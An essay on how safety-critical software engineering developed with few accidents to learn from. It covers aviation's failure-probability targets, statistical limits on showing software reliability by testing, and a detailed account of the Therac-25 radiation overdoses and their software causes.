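# How safety-critical software engineering matured with few accidents to learn from, and whether machine learning can follow

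## Safety-critical software and the experience behind engineering judgment

Safety-critical software is software whose misbehaviour can contribute to death, injury or comparable harm. It moves the control surfaces of airliners, shuts down nuclear reactors and switches the beams of radiation therapy machines on and off. Engineers have lost almost all their earlier reluctance to give software direct control of anything dangerous. Before about 1980 they seldom did so, and instead used computers for calculations and left control to people and mechanical or electrical devices.

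Boilers burst and bridges fell for generations before engineers agreed on how to build them, and engineers learned the limits of their designs from these failures. Software took on safety-critical work more quickly, without a comparable history of failure to learn from. It has mostly worked, but people disagree about why.

### Hazards, accidents and reliability

An accident is an unplanned event that causes death, injury or other serious loss. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to an accident. Fire in an aircraft's cargo hold is a hazard because the crew may not land in time. SEBoK's *System Safety*, an entry in an online guide to systems engineering, quotes the US military's definition of a hazard, which covers damage to property or the environment as well as harm to people.

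Engineers concentrate on hazards because they often can't control the other factors in an accident, such as the weather or the distance to a runway. Dealing with one hazard can create another. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2011) gives the example of a cargo fire. Designers can add a system that automatically detects and suppresses fires, but then they have to ask what could stop it from working and what new hazards it creates.

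Reliability, the likelihood that a component will do what its specification requires for a stated time, is often confused with safety. In *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, Nancy Leveson (2003) pointed out that serious accidents have happened while every component worked exactly as specified, and that a component can fail without creating a hazard. The two goals can conflict. A reactor that shuts down at every doubtful reading is a poor source of electricity, but it is fairly safe. An airliner can't shut down in mid-flight, so much of its safety depends on its systems continuing to work.

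The gap is wider for software because a program cannot hurt anyone until someone connects it to a machine. *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) describes a radiation therapy machine whose software flaws killed patients. The same flaws had been harmless on an earlier model with different hardware.

### Why software fails differently from hardware

Metal fatigues and electrical contacts corrode at rates that engineers can measure on a test bench. Leveson explains that engineers could test electromechanical systems almost exhaustively and remove the design errors before anyone relied on the product. The failures that remained in service came from random wear, so reliability was nearly the same as safety.

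Software does not wear out. The computer that runs it may break, but every copy of the program behaves the same way. When a program misbehaves on working hardware, the cause is a mistake in the code, the design or the requirements that has been there since that version went into service. An update may introduce new mistakes. A mistake has no effect until the system meets the conditions that expose it.

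A requirements flaw is an error in what engineers told the software to do, rather than in the code that does it. For example, the requirements for a fuel system might specify a sequence for pumping fuel between an aircraft's tanks that unbalances the aircraft or starves an engine. Code that followed those requirements exactly would still endanger the aircraft. Leveson attributes almost all software-related accidents to requirements flaws. Rushby reaches the same view of flight software, but cautions that manufacturers do not publish their internal data, so outsiders learn about a flaw only when it causes an incident that somebody investigates. The scarcity of accidents caused by coding errors may therefore mean that developers catch these errors in time, rather than that they make few of them.

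Software does not wear out, which weakens two remedies that engineers had long relied on, exhaustive testing and duplicate parts. A technician can test every state of a simple relay circuit. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft makers from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, acknowledges that this is not feasible for complex functions, either because nobody can determine all the states of the system or because there are too many tests to run. For example, a program that reads two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of inputs, and trying each pair once at a million tests a second would take more than 580,000 years. Most control software also responds to the order in which its inputs arrive, which adds far more cases to test.

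Duplicating a component protects well against failures caused by wear. If a pump fails on one flight in a thousand, and a second pump fails independently at the same rate, both will fail on the same flight about once in a million flights. But two computers running the same program share every mistake in it, so conditions that make one fail will make the other fail too. The nuclear industry encountered this problem early. It had calculated very low accident probabilities by assuming that its protective barriers, which worked on different physical principles, would fail independently. According to Leveson, replacing physical devices with software invalidates that assumption, and this slowed the adoption of computers in nuclear plants.

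### Engineering judgment and the record behind it

Engineering judgment is a qualified practitioner's decision that something is safe enough, based on experience and accepted practice as well as calculation. The FAA treats engineering and operational judgment as the basis of any demonstration that an aircraft's systems meet the agency's safety rule, and offers its own analytical methods to supplement that judgment.

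*Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, compared three ways of deciding which risks to accept. Baruch Fischhoff and co-authors followed it with a book, *Acceptable risk* (1981). In the report, professional judgment means letting technical experts devise the solution. "Bootstrapping" means using the risks people have lived with in the past as a guide to later decisions. Formal analysis means modelling the problem and calculating the best choice. The researchers rated the three approaches against seven objectives, including logical soundness and political acceptability, and found none of them infallible. They also warned that even the most knowledgeable experts may not fully understand new and intricate hazards, which fairly describes the position of software when it first took over controls.

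An expert's judgment is about as good as the experience behind it, and in the older industries much of that experience came from accidents. In the routine Leveson calls "fly-fix-fly", investigators reconstruct the cause of a crash, designers make changes to prevent a recurrence, and the changes eventually enter standards, codes of practice and regulations. An engineer who follows a code of practice is therefore using lessons from crashes that neither they nor their colleagues remember.

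This works best where designs change slowly, as they do in airliners and nuclear plants. The chemical industry has had the same three main hazards (fire, explosion and toxic release) for many years and has developed its codes around them. Faster change makes experience less useful, because the old lessons are still true but cover less of what can go wrong. Leveson wrote in 2003, without giving figures, that accident rates had risen on aircraft with electronic flight controls and computerised cockpit displays, and that their pilots were making different kinds of mistakes.

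This kind of judgment can work without probabilities. SUBSAFE, the safety programme that the US Navy set up after losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963, accepts as evidence only statements of fact that someone can verify by observation, measurement or test, which rules out forecasts. Leveson reports that the navy lost no SUBSAFE submarine in the following 54 years, compared with an average of one submarine every three years before. The record is impressive, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the evidence rule from the effects of other changes in submarine building over that period.

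### Aviation's failure categories

Civil aviation did attach numbers to failure conditions. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or on people, together with the failures or errors that cause it. Rushby notes that malfunction and unintended function are often more serious than loss of function. If an autopilot stops working, the pilots have to fly the aircraft themselves, but if it pushes the nose down, they have to counteract it.

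The FAA now uses five categories, in line with its European counterpart. The worse the effect, the rarer it has to be.

| Category | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
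| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

Analysts calculate the average probability by predicting how many times the condition will occur over the whole life of every aircraft of the type, and dividing by the hours those aircraft will fly. The limit in the bottom row is one occurrence in a billion hours, or roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight. The FAA defines "extremely improbable" as not anticipated during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type. The limit applies separately to each of an aircraft's many catastrophic failure conditions. Manufacturers must also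 show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and they normally cannot meet this requirement by calculating that a failure is very unlikely.

### Where one in a billion comes from

Rushby gives two derivations of the figure. One begins with an imagined fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

100 × 3,000 × 33 = 9.9 million, or about 10⁷ flight hours.

Each aircraft has 10 systems, and each system has 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, which makes 100 in all. If the fleet is to get through its life without a catastrophe, the 100 conditions together can have a rate of no more than about one in 10⁷ hours. Divided equally, that leaves each with

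10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The budget is less strict than it looks. At exactly this rate, each condition has about a 1% chance of occurring during the fleet's life. With 100 such conditions, the expected number of catastrophes is about one, so "not expected to occur" is a reasonable description of any single condition but a doubtful one of the whole set.

The other derivation starts from accidents that had already happened. The generation of aircraft before software became widespread had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them:

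10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ serious accidents from system failures per flight hour.

Dividing this among 100 failure conditions gives 10⁻⁹ again. The agreement is partly luck, since the lifetime of an imagined fleet need not match the historical interval between accidents. Both calculations also depend on the same round number of failure conditions.

In its history of that figure, the FAA traces the accident-based reasoning behind it to British regulators working on Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. They wanted the combined probability of all catastrophic failure conditions to stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Analysing every hazard to prove this turned out to be onerous and somewhat impractical, so they assumed that there were no more than 100 such conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA adopted the substance of the British guidance in 1982.

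These assumptions are now out of date. Rushby observes that recent airliner types have production runs in the thousands, fly more hours and stay in service longer. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft with the old flying hours would accumulate about 5 × 10⁸ hours, and 100 failure conditions at 10⁻⁹ per hour each would then permit some 50 catastrophes. In practice, safety has improved. The FAA has kept the figure because it has given acceptable results in service when used with fail-safe design and qualitative judgment. This is what Fischhoff and colleagues call bootstrapping, since past experience justifies a number that calculation alone could not. Electric vertical take-off aircraft have hardly any service history, but the International Federation of Airworthiness reports that European regulators plan to apply the same figure to those carrying passengers over congested areas.

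Regulators do not treat the figure as proof of safety. The FAA presents its probability values as aids to judgment, applies them only to hazards that are "statistically controllable", and says they are not goals for the accident rate. A manufacturer that calculates 10⁻⁹ still fails the test if relevant experience indicates that the failure can happen. Leveson goes further and rejects such calculations for systems that contain software. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, someone had used a probabilistic assessment to persuade decision makers that the accident could not occur. A set of accidents cannot show how often such assessments are right, but it does show that a low calculated probability offers little protection when the analysis omits the cause of the accident.

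Engineers can look up how often a type of valve sticks, but no table gives the rate at which a new program's requirements will prove mistaken, so software errors are easy to leave out of a safety calculation. For complex systems, the FAA therefore accepts "development assurance", which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. The recognised guidance for software is DO-178. Development assurance does not produce a failure rate to compare with the 10⁻⁹ target. That target came from the accidents of an earlier, largely mechanical generation of aircraft, and the people who wrote flight software had to meet it without a comparable history of their own.

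## The view that software was too young to be trusted

In the 1980s and early 1990s, several prominent software researchers thought that engineers were giving software control of dangerous machinery too soon. They argued partly from the history of engineering and partly from mathematics.

### High-pressure steam

In *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*, Leveson (1992) compared software with the high-pressure steam engine, which people had adopted before they understood it. A magazine version followed in 1994, and IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted the essay in 2021.

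James Watt's engines ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have given more power at lower cost, but Watt refused to use it because he considered the risk of explosion unacceptable. Soon after his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England produced high-pressure designs. These engines first came into wide use on steamboats, where their boilers often burst. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097 between 1816 and 1848.

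Engineers quickly learned a lot about the engine, including how steam behaves in the cylinder and how strong the materials were. They knew much less about the boiler, which was the part that exploded. They fitted valves to release steam at dangerous pressures and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising, and owners and operators took most of the blame. The designers, however, did not understand what happened inside a boiler. They had also assumed that operators would be careful, but most had little training and could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices.

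Effective boiler regulation took decades. A British parliamentary committee recommended frequent boiler inspections in 1817, but nobody acted on its advice. In Philadelphia, the Franklin Institute used the US government's first research grant for technology to study explosions for six years, and disproved several popular theories about their causes. In 1852, Congress passed an effective steamboat law, but it didn't cover locomotives or factory boilers. Britain enforced high standards later in the century. In 1905, boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States. The United States had about twice Britain's population, which explains only a small part of the 27-fold difference.

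Leveson saw the same pattern in computing, where hardware had advanced faster than methods for writing dependable software, just as steam engines had advanced faster than boilers. Standards bodies and customers were demanding techniques that hardly anyone had tested. Researchers recommended formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and check programs, but few had run experiments on whether programmers who used them made fewer errors. Many US government standards required a licensed engineer on critical projects but no similar qualification for the people who wrote the software. Some manufacturers had also begun to remove the mechanical safety devices that backed up software, as the makers of the Therac-25 did.

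Leveson wanted engineers to keep using computers. She approved of a reactor shutdown system in Ontario with about 6,000 lines of deliberately simple code, which its developers could check mathematically as well as test. By contrast, the system proposed for the Sizewell B reactor in England had 100,000 lines and several hundred microprocessors, and it combined control of the reactor with emergency shutdown, two functions that nuclear engineers had long kept separate. Her model was Elihu Thomson, an electrical inventor of the 1880s who thought high-voltage current too dangerous but developed safety devices for it, while Thomas Edison campaigned against it.

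One weakness of the comparison is that steam had killed thousands of people by 1848, whereas Leveson acknowledged that computers had so far caused few accidents. She attributed this to restraint in introducing them, so her case against software rested largely on her prediction that the risk would grow as that restraint faded.

### The gaps between tests

An engineer who sees a steel beam bend slightly more under 12 tonnes than under 10 does not need to test it with 11. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explained why this inference fails for programs. David Parnas had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft. He wrote its essays when he resigned from a panel that advised on computing for "Star Wars", the US plan for a defence against nuclear missiles.

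A beam's behavior is continuous within its normal operating range. A small change in load produces a small change in bending, so a few tests and some mathematics cover every load in between. Devices that jump between separate states lack this continuity, but engineers can test them exhaustively if they have few states, as relay circuits do. Computer chips have a vast number of states, but they consist mostly of many copies of small circuits, and engineers can test one small circuit exhaustively. Software has an enormous number of states, very little repetition and no continuity, so a correct answer for one input does not guarantee a correct answer for the input next to it.

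Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, give two simple examples. One program keeps a count in a 16-bit number, which cannot go above 65,535. It works 65,535 times, and on the next run the count returns to zero and the output is wrong. The other program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without fault for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020.

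Parnas considered two remedies. Programmers can divide software into small modules and analyse each one, but nobody can keep track of all the ways the modules interact. They can also use mathematical logic, which does not need continuity, but in 1985 the logical description of a program was often harder to understand than the program itself. He expected progress with logic to be slow, and he thought the underlying difference between software and other engineering would never disappear.

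He was more pessimistic about missile defence than about software in general, for reasons that do not apply to airliners. Nobody could test the missile-defence software under realistic conditions before a war or repair it during one. In his experience, military software became reliable only through changes made in the field, and programmers flew out to navy ships by helicopter to make them. Developers can test flight software on the ground and in the air, and can correct it between flights. They cannot interpolate between test results as a bridge builder can, which makes their work harder but does not by itself rule out reliable flight software.

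### Three billion hours

How much testing would be enough? Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), worked out the answer at NASA's Langley Research Center. Nobody can predict when the outside world will supply an input that triggers a hidden mistake, so they treated failures as random events. Suppose that each input has the same small probability *p* of causing a failure and that the program handles *K* inputs an hour. The chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is then

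1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*) ≈ 1 − e^(−λ*t*),

where λ = *Kp* is the failure rate per hour.

Now suppose that testers run the program for *T* hours and see no failures. A program with failure rate λ has a chance of e^(−λ*T*) of getting through such a test. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the testers need a run so long that a program exactly at the limit would survive it only 5% of the time:

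e^(−10⁻⁹ × *T*) = 0.05

*T* = −ln(0.05) ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours.

According to Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, testers need 3 × 10ˣ failure-free hours to support a target of 10⁻ˣ failures per hour with 95% confidence, and 4.6 × 10ˣ hours for 99%. For a target of 10⁻⁹, 95% confidence requires 3 billion hours. One machine running day and night would take about 340,000 years to log that many, and a fleet of 5,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 200 years.

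Testing many machines at once shortens the wait, but not enough. Butler and Finelli calculated the average time to first failure for a system that meets a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a whole ten-hour flight. The last column below shows the 95% calculation for the hourly target.

| Machines on test | Average wait for one failure, at 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight (Butler and Finelli) | Failure-free run needed for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁹ per hour |
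|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years | about 342,000 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years | about 34,200 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years | about 3,420 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | about 34 years |

A single failure gives a very poor estimate of the failure rate. Waiting for three failures keeps the risk of a wrong verdict to a few per cent, but it would take an average of 342 years even with 10,000 machines. Butler and Finelli add that these systems are so expensive that developers can rarely put more than ten on test.

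Very slow systems are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try each input in a tenth of a second, the average wait in the middle column drops to 1.3 years. A flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second, and its designers can do little to slow it down.

### Why fixing mistakes does not shorten the wait

Developers correct the mistakes they find, so a program's failure rate usually falls during testing. Reliability-growth models fit a curve to that decline and extend it to predict the failure rate after the latest correction. If the prediction were trustworthy, testers could spend less time observing the final version.

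Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed mistakes. At ten inputs a second, the flight target requires that probability to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend continued that far, which is a huge extrapolation, the testers would have to remove 23 mistakes. The 23rd would appear about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, and finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the time was between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The model cannot save much time because the last mistakes to be found are almost as rare as the failures that the target permits.

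Data from working systems show the same diminishing returns. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the debugging of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total running time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. He also cites a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each show up roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

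Bev Littlewood considers another objection more serious for safety-critical software. A correction can introduce a new mistake, and the program's earlier history cannot show whether the latest one did. A cautious assessor therefore treats the corrected program as new and restarts the count of failure-free hours from zero. Running several independently written versions side by side does not avoid the problem, because assessors would have to measure how often the versions fail together, which takes just as long.

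### An even chance of doing as well again

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much confidence a failure-free run should give someone who starts out knowing almost nothing about the program.

Suppose this person considers every value of the failure rate λ equally likely at first. The program then runs for *t* hours without failing. By Bayes' rule, each value of λ now deserves weight in proportion to e^(−λ*t*), the chance that a program with that rate would have survived so long. Scaling the weights so that they add up to 1 gives the density *t*e^(−λ*t*). The chance of surviving another *s* hours is the average of e^(−λ*s*) over all values of λ, using those weights:

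∫₀^∞ e^(−λ*s*) × *t*e^(−λ*t*) dλ = *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*).

If *s* equals *t*, the answer is one half, so a program that has run for a year without failure has an even chance of running for a second year without failure. To have a 95% chance of getting through the next year, it would need to have already run for 19 years without failure.

The exact figure depends on what "knowing almost nothing" means. Another common starting assumption weights each failure rate λ in proportion to 1/√λ, which favors low rates and raises the chance from 50% to 71%. This difference matters little when the target is one failure in a billion hours.

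Someone who knows something about the system in advance can be much more confident that it will keep running. If their initial confidence is worth *b* hours of failure-free running, the formula becomes (*b* + *t*) ÷ (*b* + *t* + *s*). For an even chance of running 10⁹ more hours (*s*) without failure after a test of 10,000 hours (*t*), *b* has to be 999,990,000 hours. Almost all of their confidence must then come from sources other than the test. Long experience with similar designs could supply it in the older industries, but the critics doubted that software engineers had anything comparable.

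### What other evidence can add

None of these calculations implies that a program is dangerous, since even a perfect program would need the same three billion hours to justify the same confidence. Littlewood notes that his limits apply to what assessors can establish before a system enters service, and that some systems have later proved extremely reliable in use. Butler and Finelli were less careful, predicting that major disasters would almost certainly become more frequent unless developers changed their methods, even though their mathematics doesn't estimate how often real programs fail.

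Testing alone can support more modest targets. Nuclear engineers measure a reactor's protection system by how often it fails when the plant needs it. To be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, testers need about 4,600 demands without a failure. For less than once in 10,000, they need about 46,000. Engineers tested Sizewell B's protection software on the larger scale after it was licensed.

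Protection systems also come close to meeting the conditions under which Ladkin accepts such statistics. The test inputs must match those in future use, the testers must detect every failure, and no run may depend on earlier ones. A protection system that returns to the same starting state after each demand can meet the last condition. An operating system with 100 million logged failure-free hours probably can't meet the first, because its long sequences of inputs will hardly ever recur. Unnoticed dependence on the surroundings can also invalidate the result. Ladkin describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not rely on GPS at all. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

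Daniels and Tudor go further and argue that most failure-rate statistics have no place in software safety. The models assume a constant probability of failure, which their example of a counter program does not have. Littlewood defends the use of probability because people do not know when an input that triggers a failure will arrive, even though the program's response to it is fixed. The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to use a good service record as evidence. It does not make testing a way to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, because if Daniels and Tudor are right, a long failure-free run is even weaker evidence than Butler and Finelli supposed.

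Assessors can combine testing with other evidence, as they did when they licensed Sizewell B. They had records of how the developers had produced the software, results from intensive tests whose mix of demands did not match real use, and a tool-assisted analysis of the code that had failed on some of the more complex parts. The experts agreed that this evidence justified a figure of one failure in 1,000 demands, but not the original target of one in 10,000. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety showed that one in 1,000 was good enough.

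No formula produced that consensus. When a program has already passed a long test, it is hard to say how much confidence a clean analysis of its code should add, because both methods may miss the same mistakes. The arithmetic is easier in special cases. If a complex system fails once in 10,000 demands, and experts put the probability that its simple backup is perfect at 99%, they will fail together at most once in a million demands, provided the two figures are independent.

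Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject after 20 years and found that their basic argument still held. Cheap, fast computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but assessors then had to ask whether they could trust the simulation and the method of checking its answers. They also corrected the common claim that they had set a fixed limit on what assessors could demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini had shown only how the limit depends on the evidence available.

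They were also unhappy that people had used their work to defend DO-178B, the aviation software guidance then in use, which does not require a failure rate. These defenders argued that regulators were right to certify software without a figure that nobody could demonstrate. But the lack of one kind of evidence does not make another kind sufficient, and Littlewood had found no evidence that good development practice guarantees the reliability aviation needs. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that developers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case, so standards are unlikely to require it. Developers who only follow a standard may therefore miss opportunities to reduce risk.

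Littlewood expected decisions about critical software to keep depending on expert judgment. Engineers had declared recent airliners safe before they entered service, and the aircraft's later records supported their judgment, but equally competent engineers had been wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket.

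## The view that accidents taught the discipline

One explanation is that software developers made up for the lack of a long record of failure by studying a handful of accidents very closely. The usual example, still taught to computing students, is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). There was no official inquiry, so they pieced the story together from lawsuits, letters and the files of US and Canadian regulators. They had little direct information about how the manufacturer developed the software.

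### Two beams and a turntable

The manufacturer was Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company that mainly built nuclear reactors. Its machine accelerated electrons to destroy tumours. Electrons can treat shallow tissue directly, but deeper tumours need X-rays, which the machine made by firing the electrons at a target. A rotating turntable put the right equipment in front of the beam.

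| Turntable position | Beam | Equipment in the beam's path |
|---|---|---|
| Electron | 5 to 25 million electron volts, low current | Magnets that spread the beam over a safe area |
| X-ray | 25 million electron volts, about 100 times the current | A target that produces X-rays and a cone that evens them out |
| Field light | None | A mirror and a light that show where the beam will fall |

The X-ray mode needed so much current because the cone absorbed most of the beam. If the machine produced that current with the turntable in another position, the patient would receive an enormous dose.

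AECL and a French company, CGR, had earlier built the Therac-6, which produced only X-rays, and the Therac-20, which produced both X-rays and electrons. Both were versions of older accelerators that hospitals had used without computers. Adding a computer made them more convenient, but they kept the original interlocks, devices that block a dangerous action until conditions are safe. On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks prevented unsafe operation of the rest of the machine.

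AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and left out many of these interlocks, because software could do the same checks. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program and borrowing routines from the Therac-20. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently learned of the borrowed routines only after the accidents. The company produced very little documentation and tested the software mainly as part of the complete machine. The manager told hospitals that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use.

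In March 1983, AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they excluded any that remained. They considered only computer errors from faulty hardware or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. Leveson (1995), in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*, reports the probabilities: 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode. AECL did not justify either number. If the second is a probability per treatment, supporting it with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 750 million treatments without a failure.

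### Six overdoses

Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of the machines. Absorbed radiation was then measured in rads, and a typical treatment delivered about 200. A whole-body dose of 500 rads kills about half the people who receive it, although a small area of the body can survive more. The doses below are investigators' later estimates.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome | Cause |
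|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Patient lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; patient died of cancer in November | Unknown, possibly the counter fault |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Skin grafts, minor disability | Unknown |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; patient died five months later | Editing fault |
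| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Patient died three weeks later | Editing fault |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Patient, already terminally ill, died in April | Counter fault |

The patient in Marietta felt a burning heat and told the technician, who replied that a burn was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later, the company's engineers told him it could not.

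In Hamilton, the machine paused after five seconds and displayed "no dose". After a "pause", the operator could continue by pressing the P key, up to five times, while a "suspend" required them to reset everything. Operators were used to pauses, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days. The Hamilton operator kept pressing P, and the machine stopped each time, still showing no dose, until it suspended treatment.

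AECL could not reproduce the failure. Its engineers suspected one of the three small switches that reported the turntable's position, so they redesigned that part of the machine. The company then announced that its analysis showed a safety improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000, while admitting to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it was not sure what had caused the accident. Canadian regulators wanted dose malfunctions to suspend treatment, but AECL only cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. An independent consultant recommended a separate device to check the turntable's position, but the company did not install one at that time.

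The claim of a 100,000-fold improvement misled the staff at Yakima. When one of their patients developed a striped burn in December 1985, they considered many explanations and even X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. AECL, which had known about the Hamilton accident for months, wrote that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

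After the first Tyler overdose, AECL's engineers again told a hospital that an overdose was impossible, and suggested that the patient had suffered an electric shock. An independent engineering firm found no electrical fault. The hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April 1986 and overdosed another patient four days later.

### An edit within eight seconds

Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator to repeat exactly what she had done. They eventually found that the overdose depended on how fast she typed. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the editing had to be quick.

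The software ran several tasks at once, and the tasks exchanged information through shared variables. This created a race condition, an error in which the result depends on which task gets there first. The overdose happened in the following steps:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron and moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen. The software stored the X-ray mode and set a flag to record that data entry was complete.
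2. One routine looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to adjust the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator noticed her mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were over.
4. The routine was supposed to detect such changes and start again. But it looked for them only while a second flag was set, and it cleared that flag after the first of several delays, so it missed any later edit.
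5. A different task did read the new mode, and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. The first routine finished, found the "complete" flag still set and let the treatment go ahead. The flag recorded only that the cursor had once reached the bottom of the screen.

The machine now had the beam settings for X-rays and the turntable position for electrons, and the software did not check whether they matched. The operator's screen showed the correct mode and the message "beam ready".

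When the operator turned the beam on, the machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54". The manual did not explain this message. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose was either too high or too low. The chambers that measured the radiation could not measure such an intense beam correctly and indicated a very low dose, 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. During the first accident, the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she did not know that the patient was trying to get up. She pressed P to proceed, and the beam hit him again.

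The Therac-20 had the same software error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, when new students arrived, and then worked normally for months. After hearing about Tyler, he traced the problem to the unusual ways students edited the treatment data. Protective circuits on that machine stopped the beam from turning on, so over the years the error had only blown fuses and tripped breakers.

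### A counter that returned to zero

The second overdose at Yakima had a different cause. The operator had used a hand control to move the turntable to the field-light position, so he could check where the beam would fall. Before treatment, a "set" command should have moved the turntable to the X-ray position, and the software should have kept the beam off until it got there.

While the machine was getting ready, a set-up routine ran several hundred times, each time adding one to a variable called Class3. Another routine checked the turntable's position, but only if Class3 was not zero.

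The programmer had stored Class3 in one byte, which can hold only numbers from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 returned it to zero, so the software skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator happened to give the "set" command on one of those passes. The full beam came on while the turntable was still in the field-light position, with no target in the beam's path and nothing to spread it. The beam hit the steel mirror and scattered onto the patient. The machine paused with the console showing no dose, and the operator pressed P.

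AECL corrected this error by giving the variable a fixed value instead of adding to it. Its quality assurance manager said that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the overdose, but nine months later the company had not yet installed them.

Neither fault would have been easy to find by testing. Leveson notes that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL took this reliability as evidence of safety.

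### The regulators and the corrective plan

The FDA had not examined the Therac-25 in detail before AECL sold it. The company only had to show that the machine was substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market. Manufacturers had to report serious injuries, but hospitals did not.

After the Tyler accidents, AECL sent its customers a letter telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the switch. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger. On 2 May 1986 the agency declared the machine defective and demanded a corrective action plan.

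AECL's first plan had six items, including a correction for the editing fault and a new circuit to shut down the beam. The FDA asked for details of the software and a test plan. In September, AECL replied that there was no single test plan, but that its changes would improve safety "by many orders of magnitude". The plan went through five revisions before it was final.

The second Yakima accident changed the FDA's approach. Fixing the two known faults would not protect patients from unknown ones, and an FDA official wrote in an internal memo that the agency could not find every way the software might fail. Leveson and Turner report that in February 1987 the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. The FDA also insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable.

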